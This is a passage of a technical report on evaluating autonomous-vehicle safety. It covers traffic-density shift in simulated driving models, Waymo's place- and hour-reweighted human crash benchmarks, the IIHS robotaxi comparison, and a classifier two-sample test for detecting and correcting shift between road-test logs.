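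In a second task, merging from a slip road, density mattered much less. As traffic thickened, the success rate of the version trained among identical drivers fell only from 95.9% to 91.9%. With density unchanged, moving it from identical to varied drivers cut its success rate from 98.5% to 56.0%. Top speed was especially important. When Lin, Xie and Liu varied every setting in training except top speed, the success rate among varied drivers was 65.0%, compared with 99.3% when they varied top speed too. The top speeds differed by only about 1 m/s either side of the standard setting. Drivers sped up as American streets emptied in 2020, so a model from that period could have had trouble with changed speeds as well as changed density.

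In *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained one simulated car at a fixed traffic density of 0.1 vehicles per lane for every 10 metres of road, and another at densities from 0 to 0.4. The second did consistently better, including at 0.5 and 0.6, densities absent from both cars' training. Data from emptied streets would resemble the narrow training range, with too few dense scenes to learn from.

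Moderate errors in traffic density may matter less when developers adapt a model to a new city in simulation. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method that adapts a driving policy from Boston to Singapore by training it in simulated Singapore traffic, without recordings of local drivers. Moderate errors in the assumed density barely changed the results, but severe errors made the simulated scenes too sparse or too crowded to be much use. A density estimate based on traffic in April 2020 could easily have contained an error that severe.

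These cars are all simulated, with software that chooses its own actions directly, and are far simpler than a commercial ADS. The results show that training in thin or uniform traffic can leave a hidden weakness, but the size of the effect would not carry over to a robotaxi. No published study appears to have trained a driving or motion prediction model on lockdown recordings and tested it in ordinary traffic. This may be partly because developers collected little new data in spring 2020 and worked mainly with older recordings. Researchers could test the effect of lockdown data directly by training two copies of one model on equal amounts of driving from the same streets, one from April 2019 and the other from April 2020, and comparing their forecasts on merges and crossings from a later year.

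### Unfamiliar scenes and wrong forecasts

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would not reliably predict bad driving, because a model can drive well in conditions missing from its training data. RIP completed 97.5% of its trials on hills, although its training data contained none. A detector that flagged every hill would have correctly identified the shift, but nearly all of the flagged trials would have been completed successfully.

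The Shifts results include the opposite case, in which a score is poor at recognising shift but good at finding errors. Malinin and colleagues ranked forecasts by uncertainty, replaced them with the true paths one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the remaining error over the whole process. For the ensemble described earlier, the average forecast error before any replacement was 1.08 metres, with each path weighted by the model's confidence in it. Replacing forecasts in random order would therefore give about 0.54 metres. Replacing them by uncertainty gave 0.26 metres, so the more uncertain forecasts did tend to be worse, even though the same kind of score separated new cities from Moscow hardly better than chance. Finding likely errors is more useful to a planner than recognising a new city, because a difficult junction in Moscow calls for more caution than an easy one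 in Tel Aviv.

Malinin and colleagues suggest that a car respond to an alarm with extra caution or a request to a remote operator. But snow across a whole city could set off the alarm in every car at once, and the requests would then pile up as they did during San Francisco's power cut.

A detector can also fail to flag a change in people's behaviour when the scene looks ordinary. A photograph of a clear, quiet street looks much the same whether the approaching car is doing 25 mph or 50. A monitor that follows tracks is more likely to flag the speed, provided that such speeds were rare in its training data. Neither method can detect that a pedestrian used to empty roads will step out without looking until the pedestrian does so.

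Any detector that judges one scene at a time can also miss the shift caused by emptied streets. Ordinary training data includes quiet streets, on Sunday mornings for instance, so each lockdown scene may look familiar. Only the proportion of quiet scenes has changed, and an analyst has to compare whole road-test logs to detect that.

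## Waymo's human benchmark, reweighted by place and hour

Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles in commercial districts and in the evening than human drivers in the same city do, so the average human crash rate is a poor benchmark for them. Chen and colleagues, all Waymo employees, developed a way to estimate a better benchmark by reweighting public crash records to match where and when Waymo's cars drive.

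### The reweighting formula

The reweighted benchmark starts from human crash rates for whole counties, which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated from police reports in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*. The rates cover passenger vehicles on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two cars counts as two. Waymo's record also counts every Waymo vehicle that crashes. The national rates for 2019 and 2020 count crashes, so they would be too low to use here.

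Chen and colleagues then apply the first section's formula for an overall rate, with slices such as hours of the day or squares on a map. They keep the human crash rate in each slice, λₛ, but weight it by Waymo's share of miles there, wₛ, instead of the human share. This gives the adjusted benchmark B:

B = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₙλₙ

Dividing B by the ordinary human rate gives a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.10 means average drivers would crash 10% more often per mile if they drove where and when Waymo does.

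The table works through the sum for police-reported crashes in San Francisco, with each crash rate relative to the city's average.

| Time of day | Waymo's share of miles | Human share of miles | Human crash rate | Waymo's share × crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 | 0.073 |
| 6–9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 | 0.059 |
| 9 a.m.–3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 | 0.151 |
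| 3:30–6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 | 0.289 |
| 6:30 p.m.–3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 | 0.506 |

The last column adds up to about 1.08, and rounding in the table can explain the difference from the published multiplier of 1.07. The reweighting effectively counts each human crash in the evening 1.68 times (40.5% divided by 24.1%) and each one around midday 0.41 times.

The same check fails for crashes with a serious or fatal injury. The printed rates give a multiplier of 1.19, but Chen and colleagues report 1.12, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 1.17. Rounding cannot explain a gap that large, so either the table contains an error or the published multiplier came from different data.

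The first section's example reweighted the ADS's record to represent ordinary traffic. Here the human record is reweighted to match where and when Waymo drives, which is easier because people drive almost everywhere at all hours. But the result applies only to Waymo's mix of miles. In the invented city, an ADS with 80% of its miles on busy streets would crash 26% less often than people driving the same mix, and one with 15% on busy streets would crash 40% less often. Both comparisons are fair, but a regulator couldn't use either to predict what would happen if the ADS took over all driving in the city.

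### Adjustment by place

The adjustment by place uses map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres as its slices. Chen and colleagues used 21.9 million rider-only miles that Waymo had driven in three counties by the end of June 2024. They took the human crashes from 2022 police reports and estimated human mileage by multiplying the length of each road by its average daily traffic. Where a road crossed several cells, they divided its mileage among them in proportion to the length of road in each.

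| Outcome of crash | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious or fatal injury | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Fatal | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

In San Francisco, the adjustment raises the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. An ADS with half the unadjusted human rate would be 50% safer than human drivers before the adjustment and 64% safer after it.

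The multiplier of 1.38 has a 90% interval of 1.35 to 1.41, and the multiplier for fatal crashes in San Francisco has one of 0.88 to 1.34. Chen and colleagues obtained these intervals by repeating the calculation 1,000 times with random weights on the crashes. The intervals account for chance in where crashes happened, but not for errors in the estimated mileage.

The multiplier also changed as Waymo's service grew. Waymo had driven its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco by January 2023, most of them in the Sunset, a south-western district with relatively few human crashes per mile. The multiplier was then below 1, so the adjustment would have made Waymo's record look worse. As the service spread, particularly into the busy north-east, the multiplier rose above 1 and levelled off. If an ADS had half the human crash rate in every cell, its crash rate would rise by 38% as the multiplier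 went from 1 to 1.38. An analyst who compared crash rates before and after that rise without adjusting for place might wrongly conclude that the software had got worse.

The multiplier also differed between Waymo's two fleets in Phoenix. It was 1.01 for the older Chrysler minivans, which drove 909,000 miles, all in the suburb of Chandler, and 1.14 for the Jaguar cars, which also served downtown Phoenix and Scottsdale.

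### Adjustment by hour and day

The federal traffic estimates behind the map cells do not divide mileage by hour, so Chen and colleagues used 2016 figures published by San Francisco's transport authority for the time-of-day table and could not adjust for place and hour together. If the two effects were independent, the combined multiplier for police-reported crashes would be 1.38 × 1.07, or about 1.48. They may well not be, because a nightlife district can be much riskier at 2 a.m. than it is on average over the day.

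*Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study that Waymo announced in July 2026, adjusts the human benchmark for both place and time. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues matched 2023 crash records with traffic volumes from the data company Inrix in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times at weekends. People who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the ordinary crash rate.

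The table compares Waymo's 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 with this adjusted benchmark. The last column shows the estimated difference without the adjustment, using the lowest and highest multipliers for every outcome.

| Outcome | Difference from adjusted benchmark | 95% interval | Difference from plain benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% | −69% to −75% |
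| Airbag deployed | −86% | −80% to −93% | −76% to −80% |
| Serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% | −83% to −86% |

The adjustment makes Waymo look safer, but most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers appears without it. Waymo also had significantly lower rates of injury crashes and airbag crashes in every period of the day the study examined, so its overall rates do not hide a poor record at certain times.

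Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* estimates that its vehicles had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Given the 82% difference, this implies that Waymo's vehicles had about 80 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 440.

Newer totals are similar. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo had 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. The article overstates how closely the two groups match when it says the humans drove identical routes over the same period. Waymo's published adjustments use average crash rates for areas and hours, and the time-of-day study takes its human crashes from 2023 alone.

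### Why night streets are risky

Drivers on nearly empty streets have few other vehicles to hit, so the high crash rate after midnight may seem odd. Waymo attributes it to fatigue, darkness and impaired driving. A small number of dangerous drivers can have a large effect on the average. Suppose nine drivers in ten after midnight are as safe as by day, with a crash rate of 1, and the tenth is drunk or exhausted and has a rate of 20. The average rate is then

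0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9

although most of the drivers are no worse than usual. By day, many more careful drivers would dilute the effect of the same number of dangerous ones. The 2020 lockdown had already shown that thin traffic does not guarantee a low rate of severe crashes.

A daily average hides this danger because only about 1.5% of human miles fall in these four hours. If the crash rate in those hours is four times the average, they account for just 6% of human crashes. Waymo's cars drive about four times as large a share of their miles overnight, roughly 6%, so the same hours would contribute 0.24 to the adjusted benchmark, on a scale where the average human crash rate is 1.

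A coarse time slice can hide differences in rate between its hours. Chen and colleagues used a single slice from 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m., with a relative rate of 1.25. If 1.5 of the slice's 24.1 percentage points of human mileage came after midnight, at three times the average rate, the relative rate before midnight would be about 1.13. If 6 of Waymo's 40.5 percentage points also came after midnight, splitting the slice there would raise the multiplier from 1.08 to 1.14. Finer slices may explain part of the larger adjustment in the 2026 study, although that study also covers other cities and adjusts for place.

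Much of the danger in human driving at night comes from conditions such as drunkenness, which an ADS does not share, although it still has to avoid drunk drivers. A high human benchmark at night therefore does not mean that night driving is equally hard for an ADS.

### Fatal crashes and freeways

The second study in Waymo's 2026 announcement estimates human rates of involvement in fatal crashes for the 50 most populous US urban areas. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis had 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A national average would be about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. An analyst who used it would therefore conclude that an ADS exactly as dangerous as Boston's drivers was about 67% safer than human drivers.

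Waymo does not yet compare its own fatal crash rate with these baselines, because fatal crashes are too rare. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues emphasise in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that publishing the benchmarks first lets other researchers criticise them before anyone knows whether they will favour the company, and leaves the company less freedom to choose favourable ones.

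The fatal crash rate also varied by road type, and across the 50 areas it was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) gives a national ratio of 2.7 for 2023, counting deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Freeways have barriers between opposing lanes, no junctions and few pedestrians.

As robotaxis move onto freeways, a benchmark from surface streets alone becomes too generous to them. Suppose a fleet drives 30% of its miles on freeways, where the human rate of fatal crashes is 1, and the rest on streets where it is 2.3. The correct benchmark is

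0.7 × 2.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.91

so the surface-street figure of 2.3 is 20% too high. Freeways also differ from one another. Scanlon and colleagues found 2.4 vehicles in injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix, a ratio of nearly 3.5.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the vehicle's sensors. This removed many trivial contacts that human drivers would never report. That left Waymo with 64 crashes, including doubtful cases, in about 50 million miles of driverless operation.

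| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Teoh and colleagues matched the human data by urban area and year and excluded freeways, but they did not adjust for hour of day or for district within each area. Their overall human rate weights each area by its share of human miles. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of those miles but 10% of Waymo's. Reweighting the four areas' human rates by Waymo's miles lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and makes Waymo's advantage 67%. Reweighting by both area and year gives a human rate of 4.12 and an advantage of 69%. The different mix of cities therefore hardly affects their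 overall result.

Location within the San Francisco area matters much more. The human data include Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo mostly drove in San Francisco itself. Waymo had 1.56 police-reported crashes per million miles, 35% below the human rate of 2.40 for the wider area. Chen and colleagues found human rates of 5.86 for San Francisco County and 8.08 after weighting by Waymo's miles, which would put Waymo's rate 73% and 81% lower, respectively. These human rates come from different years and methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that IIHS understates Waymo's advantage in the city. The 35% difference is also uncertain because it is based on only 25 crashes, and its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 58%.

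This supports Waymo's general finding but doesn't replicate the adjustment, and it still relies on Waymo's mileage data. In March 2025, Waymo added a public file showing how its mileage is distributed by place (Waymo, 2025), so outsiders can repeat the adjustment by map cell. Repeating the adjustment by hour would also require Waymo's mileage by hour. No outside group appears to have published a full replication of either adjustment.

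Comparisons of crash types avoid the mileage problem. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds that the share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless crashes is 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the ratio is 0.23 to 0.46, although this evidence depends more on how a language model classified the crash descriptions. Both differences remain when the study reweights the human crashes to match ADS driving conditions. A smaller share does not prove a lower rate, but Teoh and colleagues found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile.

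Their rates also help check the assumption behind quasi-induced exposure that cars get struck in proportion to how much they drive. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. If the true figure is close to 40%, the method underestimates how much Waymo's cars drove and makes them look worse at avoiding rear-end crashes than they are.

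### Errors that remain

The human mileage estimates may be a larger source of error than the published intervals suggest. In the IIHS data, the human crash rate fell by 25% in San Francisco between 2023 and 2024 and rose by 22% in Phoenix, though the number of crashes fell by only 4% and 1%, respectively. Most of the change came from the recorded mileage, which rose by 29% in San Francisco and fell by 18% in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. The crash counts behind a single-year benchmark would not reveal such an error. If the benchmark in the 2026 time-of-day study were a third too high, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 76%.

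The age of the human data adds to this uncertainty. The data come from 2016, 2022 and 2023, while Waymo drove most of its miles later. Commuting and nightlife may have changed in between.

The missing adjustment for severe weather probably matters less, because only 4.9% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened on wet roads. Removing all of those crashes but none of the miles driven would lower the human crash rate by only about 5%.

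Speed limits may matter more. About 48% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Roads with limits above 45 mph had 20% of the human crashes and none of Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit, so they could not tell whether Waymo avoided crashes on fast roads or drove there less. Reweighting by map cell only partly corrects for this, because a cell can contain both a residential street and a fast main road.

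Human crash counts based on police records omit unreported crashes. Waymo (2025) removed police-reported crashes from the results on its safety website because California's records omit many crashes with only property damage. For injury crashes, Chen and colleagues assume that police records miss 32%, which raises the human count by 47%. Teoh and colleagues call this kind of correction reasonable but note that it assumes unreported human crashes resemble the minor ones in robotaxi reports. If the 2026 study made the same correction, leaving it out would reduce Waymo's 82% advantage to about 74%. Chen and colleagues do not adjust the counts for airbag crashes or serious injuries, where the 2026 study finds advantages of 86% and 90%.

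Robotaxis also often crash with nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that 28% of the more serious crashes involving empty automated vehicles caused an injury, compared with 44% for occupied ones and 66% for human-driven cars. If Waymo's injury rate rose by the ratio of 44 to 28, its 82% advantage would shrink to about 72%. But occupied vehicles may also drive at different times and on different routes, which could explain part of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, although Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic from empty robotaxis could reduce or reverse it.

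If the mileage error, the missing reports and the empty cars all had these full effects at once, Waymo would still have about 45% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because many human injury crashes do go unreported. It suggests that Waymo does have fewer injury crashes, though the exact percentage depends on the benchmark.

### Which human driver to compare with

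Even a perfectly matched human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider this average a legitimate benchmark because it compares an ADS with how people actually drive, but they add that beating it does not make a system "safe". David Harkey, the president of IIHS, also noted in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that human drivers can be impaired or drowsy.

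Using the average makes the most sense for measuring how robotaxis affect the number of crashes in a city. If they replace a representative sample of human driving at the same places and hours, they replace miles driven drunk as well as sober. Removing drunk drivers from the benchmark would then hide part of the benefit. The average is also the easiest rate to calculate, since police records and traffic counts already cover all drivers.

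The case against including impaired drivers in the benchmark is that society does not accept drunk driving as a standard for people, so it should not accept it for machines. In *Building Scientific Consensus*, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo acknowledge the expectation that an ADS should perform at least as well as an unimpaired driver. They cite Goodall's estimate of the crash rate of a "model" driver who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. According to *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, this driver crashes at two thirds of the average rate.

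By that standard, Waymo's 82% advantage in injury crashes falls to 73%. But two thirds is an average over all driving, and the gap between careful and average drivers is probably wider at night. In the earlier after-midnight example, sober drivers had a rate of 1 and the average was 2.9. An ADS 82% below that average would have a rate of 0.52, about half the sober drivers' rate. For Waymo to have a higher crash rate overall than a careful driver, the careful driver would have to crash at less than 18% of the average rate on the same mix of miles. That seems unlikely, partly because careful drivers also get hit by careless ones.

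Professional drivers are another possible benchmark, since a robotaxi carries paying passengers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* uses crashes that Uber reported to the CPUC for its human drivers in San Francisco in 2020. However, traffic was abnormal in 2020, and Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues object that these reports follow no common standard and omit the severity of each crash. Such data cannot support a close comparison of crash rates.

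Another objection is that crash rates cannot show whether a car drove with proper care in a particular place. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) discusses a crash on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo's defenders argued that a person would have hit the child at a higher speed. Waymo also uses a stricter standard than the average driver, a hypothetical driver who is never impaired and always watches the road, but such a driver could still approach a school too fast. Philip Koopman instead argues for comparing the car with a "careful and competent" driver, who would have slowed down before the child appeared because of the crossing guard, the double-parked cars and the children nearby.

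Koopman's standard is harder to apply. Changing Lanes points out that two professional drivers may choose different speeds on the same street without either being wrong, so investigators could use any crash as proof that the car should have been slower. Companies might respond by avoiding complicated streets and running robotaxis only on wide, empty roads after midnight. The objection is weaker near a school at drop-off time, where the need for caution is obvious in advance. The article therefore proposes definite rules for places such as school zones and construction sites, and disclosure without a presumption of fault elsewhere.

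The article also considers the harm that delay could cause. If regulators keep a system off the road because it only beats the average driver, impaired people will drive some of the miles it could have driven. The article replies that a system held to the professional standard would replace those drivers too, and would drive more carefully around children. Otherwise, the argument from delay could justify deploying any system that beats the average driver, no matter how it drives near a school.

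How much a robotaxi improves safety at night also depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. Someone who would have driven home drunk gains far more than the average comparison implies, while someone who would have taken a taxi with a sober driver gains less. The adjusted benchmark is the same for both trips because it matches only place and time. A survey of late-night passengers could help estimate how common each kind of trip is.

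## A test for shift in road-test logs, from Tsinghua University and DiDi

Waymo's adjusted human benchmark divides driving by map cell and hour, categories its analysts chose in advance. Road tests from two different weeks can have the same mix of both and still differ, for instance because roadworks push other cars into the test vehicle's lane. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) search the recorded scenes for such differences and then correct for them. They work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company.

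Lu and colleagues want to compare software versions fairly. Developers release new versions often, so each gets a limited road test, and a version tested in easier traffic will look better than it is. Run-time detectors check one scene at a time and can miss such a difference, so the researchers compare one whole log with another.

### From a recorded scene to 64 numbers

Their main dataset contains about 177,000 scenes of 10 to 15 seconds in which another vehicle cuts in. Each scene records the position, heading, speed, type and size of up to 128 road users, the test car's own movement and the layout of the road. Scenes with different numbers of road users are hard to compare directly, so an encoder condenses each one into 64 values. During training, a decoder reconstructs the scene from these values and predicts features such as the time to collision, so scenes with similar movements end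 up with similar values.

To check the encoding, Lu and colleagues sorted the scenes into 27 clusters. The rate of unwanted events differed widely between clusters, with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, so the encoding captures something about risk. Clusters with larger shares of the automatically detected events also tended to have larger shares of the problems that human operators reported over a year (a correlation of 0.76). This second check is weaker because a cluster with many scenes will tend to have many of both.

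### The classifier test

The comparison uses a classifier two-sample test, which *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes. An analyst labels the scenes from one period 0 and those from the other 1, shuffles them, and sets some aside. The analyst then trains a classifier on the rest to predict the label, measures its accuracy on the scenes set aside, and compares that accuracy with chance. If the scenes from both periods come from the same distribution, the classifier can't tell them apart and is right about half the time.

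For an accuracy a, Lu and colleagues define the classifier's advantage as

γ = max(0, a − ½)

Doubling γ gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two periods. This distance is the largest difference in the share of any kind of scene, from 0 for identical periods to 1 for periods with nothing in common. In the first section's invented city, busy driving fell from 60% to 15% of scenes, a distance of 0.45. The best possible classifier would assign every busy scene to the ordinary period and every quiet one to the lockdown. It would be right about 60% of the ordinary scenes and 85% of the lockdown scenes, or 72.5% on average, so γ is 0.225 and 2γ is 0.45. A weaker classifier would miss some of the difference, so 2γ is only a lower bound.

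Smaller shifts take more test scenes to detect. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test at the 5% significance level needs about 55 scenes for an 80% chance of detecting a shift if the classifier's true accuracy is 66.5%, about 1,400 if it is 53.3%, and about 15,500 if it is 51%. With enough scenes, almost any two weeks will show a statistically significant difference. Lu and colleagues therefore base the next step on the size of the advantage, using its lower confidence bound to allow for chance.

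| Lower bound on γ | Accuracy | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Below 51% | Treat the periods as alike |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 51% to 60% | Locate the difference and reweight |
| Above 0.1 | Above 60% | Report a global shift and stop |

The lower threshold is meant to be just outside the range that chance would produce in a test of about 20,000 scenes. The usual 95% margin at that size is 0.7 percentage points, though the paper gives 0.5. The upper threshold is a judgement from experience. Above 60%, the periods differ almost everywhere, and Lu and colleagues found that searches for particular differences became unstable.

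Neither threshold reflects how dangerous the differing scenes are. Suppose a situation makes up 2% of ordinary driving and is absent from the log. The distance is then 0.02 and the best possible accuracy is 51%, so the procedure would probably treat the periods as alike. But if that situation is 50 times as risky as the rest of the driving, it accounts for about half of all events in ordinary driving.

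### Older two-sample tests

Most older tests handle only one variable at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, which could show the share of cars below each speed. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test compares average ranks, so it can miss a change that doesn't move the centre. In an experiment by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, it was the worst at telling a bell curve from a heavier-tailed curve with the same centre and spread.

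Kernel tests such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can handle many variables because they compare pairs of scenes using a similarity measure, but the analyst usually has to choose that measure. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) shows that the classifier test is almost a special case of MMD in which the trained classifier provides the measure.

Lu and colleagues tried the classifier, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, MMD and a fourth test on synthetic data with a single variable. All four detected both a local shift and a much larger global one, and none gave a false alarm when there was no shift. The classifier's accuracy was 53.1% for the local shift and 64.9% for the global one, but its p-value was 0.012 for both. Those p-values came from shuffling the labels only 60 to 80 times, and the smallest p-value possible with 80 shuffles is 1/81, or 0.012. More shuffles would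 allow smaller p-values, but accuracy would still be a better measure of the size of a shift. On this simple data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the local shift by far the most clearly, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁶.

The older test can also work well on complicated data that has been suitably encoded. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, applied many artificial shifts to two image collections. With 100 shifted images, a classifier trained to tell shifted images from originals detected 21% of the shifts, while Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each output of an existing image-recognition network detected 47%. With 10,000 images, the figures were 67% and 79%. An analyst with road-test logs could run the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the 64 numbers as a quick check.

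Rabanser and colleagues also point out that encoding can hide a shift, because different inputs may produce the same numbers. The inputs that Lu and colleagues list don't include weather or light, so their test would detect rain only if it changed how vehicles moved.

### Locating and reweighting the difference

If the shift is moderate, the procedure next looks for the scenes that differ. For each scene, it finds the nearest neighbours, the scenes whose 64 numbers are most similar to its own, and averages the classifier's estimates of how likely they are to come from the target period. An average near one half means that such scenes are about equally common in both periods. A second check counts the neighbours from each period and tests whether the imbalance is larger than chance would explain. The neighbourhoods with the strongest imbalance become the regions to reweight.

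Let pₖ be the share of the logged scenes that fall in region k, and qₖ the share of the target scenes. Each logged scene then gets the weight

w = min(qₖ / pₖ, B) inside region k, and w = 1 elsewhere

where B is a cap that keeps a few scenes from dominating the result. Lu and colleagues give no value for it. The corrected event rate is

μ = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where ℓ is 1 for a scene with an event and 0 for any other. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the result between 0 and 1 even when the weights do not average 1.

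The ratio qₖ/pₖ estimates the density ratio, which is how much more common a kind of scene is in the target than in the log. Analysts can also estimate the density ratio directly from the classifier. With equal numbers of scenes from both periods, the formula in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reduces to h/(1 − h), where h is the estimated probability that a scene comes from the target. An h of 0.95 gives a weight of 19 and an h of 0.99 gives 99, so a small error in h near 1 greatly changes the weight. Counting scenes within regions avoids this but gives every scene in a region the same weight.

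In the synthetic example with a local shift, 10% of the target data formed an extra cluster, and the metric was the share of values above 1.5. That share was 0.4097 in the target and 0.3466 in the log. Reweighting raised the estimate to 0.3915, reducing the error from 0.0631 to 0.0182. The estimate was still too low, partly because the method fixes the weight at 1 outside the region. With a tenth of the target data in the cluster, all other values were 10% rarer than in the log and should have had a weight of 0.9. Dividing by the sum of the weights offsets most of that mistake.

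### Results on real road tests

Lu and colleagues then compared real logs from a single software version. Between weeks in the same region, the classifier's accuracy was 53.3%, which implies a distance of at least 0.067. Between regions in the same week, it was 66.5%, which implies a distance of at least 0.33. The second accuracy is 0.165 above chance, which exceeds the upper threshold, so the procedure stops and produces no corrected rate for a fleet that moves to another region.

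The smaller figure depends heavily on the classifier. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that this dependence can bias such tests. When Lu and colleagues varied the type of classifier, the amount of training data and other settings, the average accuracy at telling weeks apart ranged from 52.6% to 57.7%, which corresponds to distances of 0.05 to 0.15. Regions differed from each other more than weeks did in every set of experiments.

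Between weeks, the search found three recognisable changes:

- Large vehicles cut in more often in the earlier period.
- U-turns were more common in the later period, after a change of test routes.
- Temporary roadworks made the test car slow down, and other vehicles then cut in ahead of it.

A test manager could confirm all three changes from the route plan or video. The map cell and hour would not have distinguished large vehicles from small ones.

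Lu and colleagues applied the correction to a proprietary score of passenger discomfort, counting an event whenever the score passed a threshold. Starting from one week's log, they estimated the event rates of two later weeks to within 0.96% and 0.50% of the recorded rates. These errors are small, but there was little to correct. In one comparison between weeks, the uncorrected rates were 6.24% and 6.08%, a relative difference of about 2.6%. Even if all 177,000 scenes had been split between those two weeks, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.11 percentage points, so the gap of 0.16 points could easily be chance.

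A second experiment used all kinds of scenes from three consecutive days, about 90,000 a day.

| Target | Day 1 rate | Recorded target rate | Corrected rate | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 1.100% | 1.149% | 1.141% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Day 3 | 1.100% | 1.176% | 1.165% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

The correction removed about 85% of the gap on both days. This is surprisingly good. A day with about 1,000 events has a chance error of roughly 3% in its rate, so one would expect errors of about that size even after a perfect correction for the mix of scenes. The two results may be due to luck, or the researchers may have chosen settings that suited these days.

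Another explanation is that the encoder receives the test car's own speed and acceleration, and the discomfort score depends on the same movements. Two scenes with nearly the same 64 numbers are therefore likely to have nearly the same score. The procedure partly matches the events themselves when it matches the mix of these numbers, which removes some of the chance error as well.

That is harmless while the software stays the same, but it could undermine a comparison between versions. If a new version braked more gently, the encoder would give its scenes different numbers, the classifier would detect a shift, and reweighting could remove part of a real improvement. Lu and colleagues kept the software fixed in every pair of logs they compared, so they did not test for this problem. Giving the encoder only data on the road and on the other vehicles' movements before the test car reacted would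 reduce the problem.

The problem is hard to avoid because the weights require a sample of scenes from the target conditions. If the same software has already driven enough in those conditions, its event rate there is known, so no correction is needed. The method is useful when an older version or another vehicle recorded the target scenes, but then differences in driving style mix with differences in traffic.

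The choice of encoder also affects which regions are reweighted. When Lu and colleagues used 10 numbers per scene instead of 64, the corrected rate was about as accurate, but the reweighted regions hardly overlapped with those found with 64. An accurate corrected rate therefore does not prove that the procedure found the right differences. With 128 numbers, the search found no regions to reweight.

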